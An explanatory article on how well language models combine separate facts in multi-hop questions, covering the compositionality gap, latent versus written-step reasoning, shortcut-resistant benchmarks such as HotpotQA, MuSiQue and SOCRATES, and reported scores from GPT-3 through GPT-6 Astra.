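# Multi-hop inference in language models: how well they combine separate facts, and whether explicit argument structures help

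## What it means to combine separate facts

Multi-hop inference means combining two or more facts to reach an answer that none of them gives alone. A fact here is one statement that a person or program can know or look up on its own, such as who performed a song. Much of the research is on large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of it and are used in assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can answer two simple questions correctly and still get the question that combines them wrong. Anyone who relies on a model for an answer that rests on several facts therefore has to consider whether it combined them correctly, as well as whether each fact is right.

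The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires two facts: John Lennon performed Imagine, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. A hop is one step of inference that uses one fact, so this is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) call Lennon the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name but which links the first hop to the second.

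Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such questions as functions, one inside the other. In their notation the example comes out as

performer(Imagine) = John Lennon
spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono
spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

This only works if each function gives one value, so they use only relations with a single answer or one answer much better known than the rest. The "Imagine" question is of the second kind, since other singers have recorded the song and Lennon had an earlier wife, Cynthia.

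The notation also shows the order of the steps, since one must identify the performer before looking up the spouse. Other questions require several facts but in no fixed order. To add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died, for example, one can look up either number first. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested both kinds and found models noticeably better at adding several looked-up numbers than at taking the same number of hops in sequence.

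A correct answer does not prove that the model combined facts. Lennon and Ono are such a famous couple that a model might have learned to produce "Yoko Ono" whenever "Imagine" and "spouse" appear together. If a model stores the joined answer separately, correcting one of the underlying facts will leave the joined answer unchanged, a problem that Yang and colleagues raise for attempts to edit what models know. But models do combine facts at least sometimes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The swap would not have had this effect if the model had relied on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

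### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama 3, a model from Meta, the last token of "Imagine" is "gine". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, always in the same order. Biran and colleagues studied Llama 3 models with 32 and 80 layers.

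*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes two parts in each layer. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Both parts add something to the vector they receive and leave the rest in place. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the vectors h computes

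h′ = h + attention(h)
output = h′ + MLP(h′)

so later layers can read what earlier layers wrote. Researchers link the MLPs in particular with recalling facts. In the simplest picture of the Imagine question, attention brings "performer" and "Imagine" together at one position, an MLP there adds information that identifies Lennon, and later layers use that information to find Ono.

A model's facts are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Researchers can't look up a fact there as they would in a table, so they mostly infer whether a model has it from what the model does, for example by checking whether it continues "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon".

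After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the standard design, each token gets one pass through the layers. A model that has to reply "Yoko Ono" straight away must therefore look up both facts in a single pass, and it must identify Lennon early enough for the remaining layers to look up his spouse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe a case where this fails. If the network stores the performer in its 20th layer and the spouse in its 10th, it identifies Lennon only after the pass has gone through the layer that could have looked up his spouse.

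Some newer models, called looped transformers, relax the constraint by passing their internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so they can use an early layer again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

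### Where the facts are

The Imagine question, asked with no other text and no search tool, tests facts stored in the model's weights. The model must have learned both facts during training, quite possibly from unrelated documents.

A user can instead put the facts in the prompt, the text that the model receives. If the prompt gives the performer of Imagine and the spouse of John Lennon before asking the question, the model only has to connect the two facts, not recall them, which is usually easier. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the single facts perfectly, but did no better than chance when asked to immediately name the city where Russ's spouse was born. They could answer when both facts were in the prompt. Models can still fail with all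 the facts in the prompt, however. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models with 8 billion parameters were close to guessing on a puzzle of seven short sentences about who was born in the same year as whom.

The third setting is facts in documents that must first be found, such as a company's files or the web. A search program fetches passages and places them in the prompt. The model then proceeds as before, except that it also has to deal with irrelevant passages. Multi-hop questions make the search harder. A page about Lennon's marriage may never mention Imagine, so a search on the words of the question can easily miss it. Often the system has to find the performer first and then search again using Lennon's name.

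Real tasks mix the settings. For example, an assistant may read in a contract that a supplier is headquartered in Lyon and recall from its weights that Lyon is in France. Results from one setting are poor evidence about another, so it helps to know where the model got the facts when interpreting any reported score.

### Answering at once or in written steps

In latent reasoning, a model combines facts inside the network and answers immediately, without writing out any steps. A model using chain of thought writes intermediate steps before its answer. For the Imagine question, it might write that the performer is John Lennon and that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono.

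Writing out an intermediate step changes the model's computation as well as showing some of it. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input for every later token. The first layers receive it directly, and the model only has to answer the one-hop question of who his spouse was. Many recent models write such steps by default before they reply, in a separate section that developers call thinking or reasoning.

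A model can also combine facts silently while writing out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* notes that, for a chain of thought of a given length, a model that does two hops inside each written step could in principle reason twice as deep as one that does a single hop. So the ability to combine facts silently still matters for models that write their steps out. That ability has grown quickly. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra handled chains of roughly four or five hops in Subramani's informal tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*.

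### Missing, overlooked or uncombined

Suppose a model gets the Imagine question wrong. The wrong name alone does not reveal the cause, and there are three quite different possibilities.

A fact may be missing because training never supplied it, the user left it out of the prompt, or the search failed to return the passage that contains it. Careful reasoning can't make up for a missing fact, though a model might still guess correctly.

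A model may have a fact but overlook it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts that a model has stored in its weights but fails to recall from facts it never stored. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they tested whether a model had stored each one by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the key name, and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact in ordinary use by asking plain questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but, without written thinking, failed to recall 25 to 33%. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not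 recall directly.

Those storage figures are probably close to the best case, since developers are very likely to train on Wikipedia. A firm's internal records or last week's news are much more likely to be missing entirely.

Models can also overlook facts in documents. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed the two passages that a question needed among 16 irrelevant ones and compared accuracy with and without a sentence telling the model which two to use. On one set of questions, the hint raised accuracy by up to 11.49 percentage points when the passages sat where models tended to neglect them, so some of the errors made without the hint came from not noticing the evidence. The researchers treat the gain as an upper bound on such errors because the hint also spares the model from sorting through the other 16 passages, which may make it easier to combine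 the facts.

Finally, a model may have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, describe a model that can answer when X was born and who Y's closest friend is, but fails when asked, in one pass, when Y's closest friend was born. They found this in models that answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly. Systems that search for evidence have the same problem. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) distinguishes failures to find the evidence from wrong answers given after the model received it. In *Demystifying deep search* (2025), Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 72.5% for gathering enough evidence but under 25% for using it.

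The right fix depends on why the model failed. A better search engine would do little for that Qwen model, and a longer chain of thought will not supply a date that is missing from both the weights and the prompt. One failure can also cause another. If a model never identifies the performer as Lennon, nothing directs it to the passage on his marriage, so a failed first hop can look like an overlooked passage.

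### Facts as premises

In logic, a premise is a statement offered in support of another statement, called the conclusion. Yang and colleagues describe two-hop questions in these terms, with the two facts as premises. For example, the premises "John Lennon performed Imagine" and "Yoko Ono was John Lennon's spouse" together support the conclusion "Yoko Ono was the spouse of the performer of Imagine". An inferential link is a record of which premises, taken together, support or defeat a given statement. In this example, one link has to join both premises to the conclusion, because neither supports it alone.

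For the Imagine question this vocabulary adds little. Both facts do the same kind of job, each leading from one item to the next, and once they are in order the answer follows. Many practical questions are less uniform. Here is an invented one about a river crossing (Mill Bridge is an actual bridge and has nothing to do with bridge entities):

(1) Vehicle V weighs 19 tonnes.
(2) Vehicles over 18 tonnes may not cross Mill Bridge.
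(3) The limit does not apply to fire engines on an emergency call.
(4) V is a fire engine.

May V cross?

Statements (1) and (4) describe one vehicle. Statement (2) is a rule about all vehicles, and (3) is about when that rule applies. A model could retrieve all four and repeat them accurately but still have no answer, because a list doesn't show their different roles. To answer, it has to work out how the statements affect one another, including whether (3) matters for this vehicle.

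## Testing whether a question really requires several facts

When a model names the wrong spouse for the performer of Imagine, a tester can narrow down the cause by asking each half of the question separately. If the model correctly answers that Lennon performed the song and that Ono was his spouse, a missing fact can't explain the error. A right answer to the full question is harder to interpret, because the model may have combined the two facts or used a shortcut, which is a cue or memorised association that gives the right answer without the inference.

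### The procedure

A test that deals with both problems has six steps.

1. Write the combined question from known single facts. Take two facts that share an item, such as Lennon, and leave that item out of the question.
2. Ask the model each single question on its own, and note the cases where it gets both right.
3. Remove questions that invite shortcuts.
4. Delete the first clue and ask again, to see how often the model is right by guessing.
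5. Ask the combined question and score the answers.
6. Compute the compositionality gap, which is the share of wrong answers among questions whose single facts the model all knows.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give a workable method for steps 3 and 4 in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* To guard against memorised links, such as one directly from Imagine to Ono, they kept only questions whose first item and answer never appeared in the same document, across 4.8 billion documents of public training text. A model may also favour a common answer regardless of how the question begins, such as the United States for anything that ends in "the country of". They checked for this by deleting the first clue, as Biran and colleagues had done earlier. For example, one question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of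 Scarlett Johansson's birth. If a model still gets the country right when her name is replaced with "the person", it did not need to know who the person was.

The formula for the last step is

gap = 1 − P(combined answer right, given every single fact right)

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 two-hop questions. The model knows both facts for 780 of them, and it answers 468 of those 780 combined questions correctly. Then

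gap = 1 − 468/780 = 1 − 0.60 = 40%

The other 220 questions don't count, because a wrong answer there could simply come from a missing fact.

With the first clue deleted, the model still gets 78 of the 780 questions right. If all 78 are among its 468 successes and it guessed every one, only 390 successes came from combining the facts, and the gap is 1 − 390/780 = 50%. If it instead worked out every answer it could have guessed, the gap stays at 40%, so the true figure lies between 40% and 50%. Yang, Kassner and colleagues drop questions the model can guess from both counts, which here gives 1 − 390/702, or about 44%.

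This range accounts only for guesses that still work after the deletion. The deletion test misses a memorised link from "Imagine" to Ono, because removing "Imagine" from the question also removes what triggers the link. Only step 3 deals with that kind of shortcut.

The number of questions also matters, because a measured gap of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points either side with 780 questions, but over 20 points with 20. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 two-hop chains. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, recalled all 40 single facts but answered only 12 of the combined questions correctly in one wording and 14 in another, a gap of 40% or 30%. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

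Automatic marking can also produce false failures. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models solved the intermediate steps of mathematics problems but not the whole problem in 33 to 48% of cases, depending on the model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed these apparent failures, it attributed 22 to 29% of them to marking errors, such as rejecting a correct answer in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Excluding these errors lowered the range to 24 to 37%. Anyone measuring a gap should read a sample of the failures first.

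### The first measurement

The term comes from Press and colleagues' *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which come in several sizes, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. One of their question sets, Compositional Celebrities, has 8,693 questions in 17 patterns, such as the capital of the country where a celebrity was born, or the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year the celebrity was born.

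Press and colleagues found that making the models larger did not close the gap. A larger model may know more facts, and so answer more combined questions, but still fail on the same share of the questions whose facts it knows. Karmim and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this pattern when they trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on invented facts. All three correctly answered 93 or 94% of single-fact questions but about 1% of two-hop questions, although the largest had six times as many parameters as the smallest.

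Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each, including one that goes from a book to its author's birth year. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion. Most of the drop came at the smaller sizes, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion brought no improvement. These results are not directly comparable with those of Press and colleagues, who asked full questions, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten solved examples and then a bare input such as a book title.

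Models may also be able to answer some of Press and colleagues' questions from memory, without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, including every question about the capital of the birth country. A model won't necessarily memorise a link from one document among billions, so 85% is the share of questions where this shortcut is possible. Shortcuts add right answers, which would make the measured gap too small, so they don't explain the gap that Press and colleagues found. They could still distort a comparison between models of different sizes if larger models memorise more.

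### HotpotQA and its shortcuts

Other tests supply the facts in passages, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Yang, Qi and colleagues collected 112,779 such questions for *HotpotQA* (2018). They followed links from the first paragraph of one Wikipedia article to another article, showed paid online workers the opening paragraphs of both, and asked for a question that required both. In "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", Thom Yorke is the "bridge entity" that links the two articles. About a quarter of the questions instead compare two similar items, such as two basketball players. Workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer.

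For one version of the test, the researchers mixed the two necessary paragraphs with eight distractors, irrelevant paragraphs that a search program had picked for their similarity to the question. Workers sometimes wrote questions that one paragraph could answer, so the researchers moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into the training data to keep them out of the test.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from different paragraphs. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, and took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

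People could also often answer the questions without one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary. Graduate students scored 82.1 with that paragraph missing, compared with 87.4 when they had all ten.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of the bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required several hops. In 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve. In 26 others, part of the question was enough to find the answer. One of these asks about the founder of Kaiser Ventures and also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder, so the description isn't needed. Another 8 were ordinary one-hop questions, and the last 4 had wrong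 or ambiguous answers.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached much the same conclusion with a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for random choice. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given the question and options but no passages got 68% right, compared with 10% for random guessing. The wrong options were random names from the passages, and many were probably the wrong type, such as a person when the answer was a city. So for a multiple-choice test, it's worth running the model without the passages as a further guessing baseline.

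Whether a question requires several facts therefore depends partly on what other text the model is given. When the model can choose from all of Wikipedia, "the animal" no longer identifies a single paragraph. The score of Min and colleagues' model fell to 38 in that setting, though they attribute much of the drop to the search program, which often failed to find the right paragraphs.

### Building questions that resist shortcuts

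Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can answer the last question without the earlier answers with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last question succeeds with probability r, however long the chain. If p is 0.8 and there are four steps, p⁴ is about 0.41, so a model with r = 0.5 does better by skipping the earlier steps. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which r is less than pᵏ.

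To build multi-hop questions, the researchers paired single-hop questions from five existing collections so that the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. They then hid the linking name in the second question and gave it to trained question-answering models along with the passages. If the models could still find the answer, the researchers discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The researchers also removed first questions that a model could answer without any passage.

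No single question, answer or supporting paragraph appears in both the training and the test data, so a model can't score by remembering the training set. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors taken from passages that answer other questions in the collection. Workers then wrote each chain of questions as one natural question. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

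A model that reads only one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, with the same amount of training data. Leaving out the hidden-name filter raised the MuSiQue score to 59.2. Splitting the training and test data at random instead raised it to 85.1, so overlap between the two inflated the score more than badly joined questions did.

The filter is only as good as the models that run it, though. Trivedi and colleagues mostly used Longformer, which is much weaker than current models. Because the facts come from Wikipedia, a recent model may well have memorised what Longformer could only find in the passages. Their other safeguard should hold up better as models improve. For each question, they made a second version by removing every paragraph that contained the answer to one of the steps, and a model has to recognise that it can no longer answer. Under strict scoring, which gives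 credit only if the model correctly judges whether each version can be answered, the single-paragraph model scored 2.3.

### Plausible wrong chains

More recent models aren't misled by crude distractors. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three open models with an older attack that adds paragraphs containing many of the question's own words. The models did as well as they did without the added paragraphs, or slightly better. So the researchers made a harder attack by changing a detail in a HotpotQA question and having GPT-4 write two paragraphs that formed a complete chain to the altered question's answer.

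One original question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real passages lead to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. The fake passages say the team held its playoff games at a Maple Leaf Arena with room for 4,500, so a model has to notice that the question asks about home games.

GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 77.2 to 52.7. GPT-4's fell less, from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, on a sample of 250 questions. Both models are long out of date, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

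These may not be failures to combine facts. A model that answers 4,500 has chosen the wrong passages but joined them correctly. Some of the questions may also be unfair, since a playoff game can be a home game. To check, Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant lines. Individually they averaged 70.6%, and pooling their votes gave 84.6%. The researchers conclude that the fake passages don't trouble people, but no comparison group answered the same questions without the fakes.

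They also report results for one model, Llama-2-13B, on 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with human-checked sub-questions. The model got both sub-questions and the combined question right in 41.4% of cases, and both sub-questions right but the combined question wrong in 25%. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions it got wrong among those where it got both sub-questions right, which is 25/(41.4 + 25), or about 38%. Published figures often mix up this gap with the share of all questions, here 25%. In a further 10.7% of cases, the model answered the combined question correctly after failing at least one sub-question. These are about a fifth of its correct answers to combined questions, and it probably reached some of them through shortcuts.

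### Scoring every hop

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, go further and score each hop of a longer chain. Their test has 967 four-hop questions, which human reviewers checked, each with a written sub-question and answer for every hop. One question breaks down like this:

Suppose a question is which political party was founded 35 years before 1968 in the country where the playwright who wrote *Candida* held citizenship, but the number 35 is replaced by "the number of different committees of 3 that can be formed from 7 candidates." Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*, and his country of citizenship was Ireland. Seven candidates can form 35 different committees of 3. The answer is Fine Gael, the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968.

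The model receives all of this as one long question with four options. The researchers also ask each hop separately, once with the correct earlier answers filled in and once with the model's own earlier answers, mistakes included. Comparing the two shows how much a model's earlier errors reduce its accuracy on later hops.

Without written steps, GPT-5.4 chose the right final answer for 49% of the full questions. When asked one hop at a time and given the correct earlier answers, it got 85 to 87% right on each of the first three hops and 66% on the fourth. The other models also did worst on the fourth hop. Averaged across models, the error rate on that hop was 33.0% when they relied on their own earlier answers, 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct ones, so inherited mistakes account for a fairly small part of the fourth-hop errors.

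Gu and colleagues take the model's weak performance on the fourth hop as evidence of a bottleneck in composing several intermediate facts. But the model already has those facts when it reaches that hop. The last sub-questions may just be harder. For example, it is harder to know when an Irish party was founded than who wrote *Candida*.

Their better evidence that models fail to combine facts comes from questions for which a model got all four hops right separately. Without written steps, models answered only about 60% of these full questions correctly, a gap of about 40%. Each question had four options, so blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. If models either worked out the answer or guessed blindly, the share x that they worked out satisfies x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.60, so x is about 47% and the gap is closer to 53%.

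### Real facts or invented ones

All these tests use real facts, so the combination being tested may already appear in a model's training data. Most developers don't publish that data, so outsiders can't rule this out, and Yang, Kassner and colleagues had to use public text as a stand-in. Removing questions that allow shortcuts also changes the mix of those left. In their final set of 7,232 questions, about 96% have a year as the bridge entity, such as someone's birth year. A score on such a set is a poor guide to how a model handles other kinds of questions, such as those about companies and their owners.

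A tester can avoid the problem by making up the facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with Russ, Hay and the city of Showing. No document links Russ to Showing, so the model can't have memorised the answer, and the chance of a lucky guess is easy to work out. But the model first has to learn the invented facts, usually in a short extra round of training at the end. It learns real facts throughout training, from many documents that word them differently and put them next to related facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point to evidence that the extra round can make a model worse at using what it knows.

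Some researchers instead train a small model from scratch on only invented facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that controlled studies of this kind have generally corrected the model only on the final answer, whereas ordinary language models learn by predicting every token of the text. Results from these studies may therefore not hold for ordinary models. GPT-2's 1% in Karmim and colleagues' experiment is thus good evidence that a model can know single facts almost perfectly without being able to combine them, but weak evidence about how often a commercial model will fail on facts it has read about hundreds of times.

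Real facts are better for estimating how often a model will fail on the questions people actually ask, and invented facts are better for testing whether it can combine facts at all. If the questions will be about documents, the tester can put invented facts in the prompt, which avoids both memorised answers and extra training.

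## How well models combine facts without writing steps

Models have become much better at combining facts without writing anything down. In 2024 the best models could combine two facts, and only for some kinds of question. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could often chain four or five. No single test covers the whole period, though, and scores vary greatly with the kind of fact and how the model learned it.

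### Measuring each hop separately

A wrong answer to a two-hop question does not show which hop failed. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of each hop inside three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they took the model's internal vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next token. The network normally makes this conversion only after its last layer, but the researchers could make it at any layer l:

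recall score at layer l = log(probability of "Stevie" at layer l)

They then replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and compared the scores. The "Superstition" version scored higher in about 70% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the model never worked out who the singer was.

For the second hop, the researchers slightly changed the model's internal state to raise the recall score, then checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions did so in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would occur together in 42% of cases, so the combined rate adds little information beyond the two separate rates.

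Results varied a lot by type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, signs of two-hop reasoning appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed clearer signs of the first hop but not of the second, which fits Press and colleagues' finding that size did not close the compositionality gap. These measurements describe tendencies inside the model, so a model could show signs of both hops on a question and still give the wrong answer.

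### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured models' answers to SOCRATES, their set of shortcut-resistant questions. They gave 41 models each question as a sentence with a blank to fill in, and discarded any case where a model still wrote out the bridge entity. Their score is one minus the compositionality gap, so higher is better.

Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%, but scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question asking for the national anthem of the country where a given university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in a question asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%.

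So the low overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. In nearly all of them the linking fact is a year, and in only 166 is it a country. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% if the two kinds had been weighted equally. The strong result for countries held in a further check, in which the researchers searched Google for web pages that mention both the first item and the answer.

They also built a second set with almost the same mix of questions but without the safeguards against shortcuts. On average, models scored about three times as high on it, which suggests how much a test without those safeguards can overstate this ability.

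Bigger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4.

For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers had all the training text in order, so they could be certain that the first item and the answer had never appeared together. They tested 557 versions of the model saved at successive points in training. In 110 cases, the model knew both single facts at some point and was probably not guessing. In 13 of those, it also answered the combined question at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts first. So even a small model sometimes combined facts it had only read separately, but only in about one case in eight.

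### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models could learn from examples to combine facts without writing steps. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of the chains, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop questions with their answers. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in 30 different wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all stayed at chance on the test questions when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out steps.

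The result changed when one of the two facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite language, which required the model to recall on its own that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets, the model got over 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones and about 20% of the questions that combined them.

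Memorised links can't explain the 20%, since Hassan-Virtanen is fictional. The figure also understates how often the model combined facts it knew, because it didn't know a third of the real facts. If it succeeded only on questions where it knew both facts, it combined them on about 0.20/0.65 = 31% of those questions, a gap of roughly 69%.

Models also beat chance when two invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that they combine facts, because a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

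Balesni and colleagues do not know why a single real fact makes such a difference. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the number of wordings, but none of these explained it.

### Questions linked by numbers

The test on which GPT-4 scored 9.7% dates from January 2026 and uses only real facts, linked through numbers so that no document is likely to state the combined answer. A three-hop question in this style would be "What is the motto of the US state that was number X to join the Union, where X is the atomic number of zinc?" The model has to go from zinc to 30, then to Wisconsin, then to "Forward". Other questions set X to the age at which someone died or the number of seats in a state legislature, and lead to the winner of an Oscar or a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 + X.

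The dataset makes guessing hard because each pattern has many possible answers. Always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. It also leaves out facts that are too familiar. For example, "the 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so asking when the 17th president was born comes close to a one-hop question.

Missing facts explain few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, the model used to check the questions. It answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

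| Model | Text after the question | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | best of several settings | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | none | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | numbers from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | none | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | numbers from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

On three-hop questions, GPT-4 did no better than guessing and Opus 4 did barely better than guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell more sharply there than its earlier scores would suggest. It lost about 40% of its successes going from one hop to two, and about 40% of the remaining successes going from two to three. At that rate it would have got about 20% of the four-hop questions right. Either the model can't do any more steps, or the four-hop questions are harder in some other way.

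Newer models did not always do better. Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5, although Anthropic released Opus 4.5 later.

Filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300 nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score and Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score. The numbers give the model no information about the question, but the network does extra computation at each filler token before it has to answer. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Two testers could therefore get very different scores from the same model and questions if only one repeats the question. The researcher who built the question set considers the higher scores a better guide to risk, since a model in real use usually has plenty of other tokens in its context.

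Gemini's scores are somewhat less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the researcher wrote the start of the answer for the model, limited replies to 20 tokens and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support his estimate, because a model using hidden reasoning should have been able to answer those too.

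Two-hop scores also depended on the kind of fact. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

A related test compared recalling separate facts with using one fact to find the next. When models had to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Opus 4.5 can almost always name the element for a given atomic number, so nearly all of its drop came from having to do so with a number it had just worked out without writing it down.

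These results go against Leo Gao's guess in January 2023 that future models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. He asked on the prediction-market site Manifold whether by 2026 a model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without writing out steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right 128 times out of 128. In a harder question, he asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

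### GPT-6 Astra

A smaller, less formal test in September 2026 covered longer chains of facts. A tester put 24 questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them to give the final answer on the first token. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per question, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. The tester had just made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

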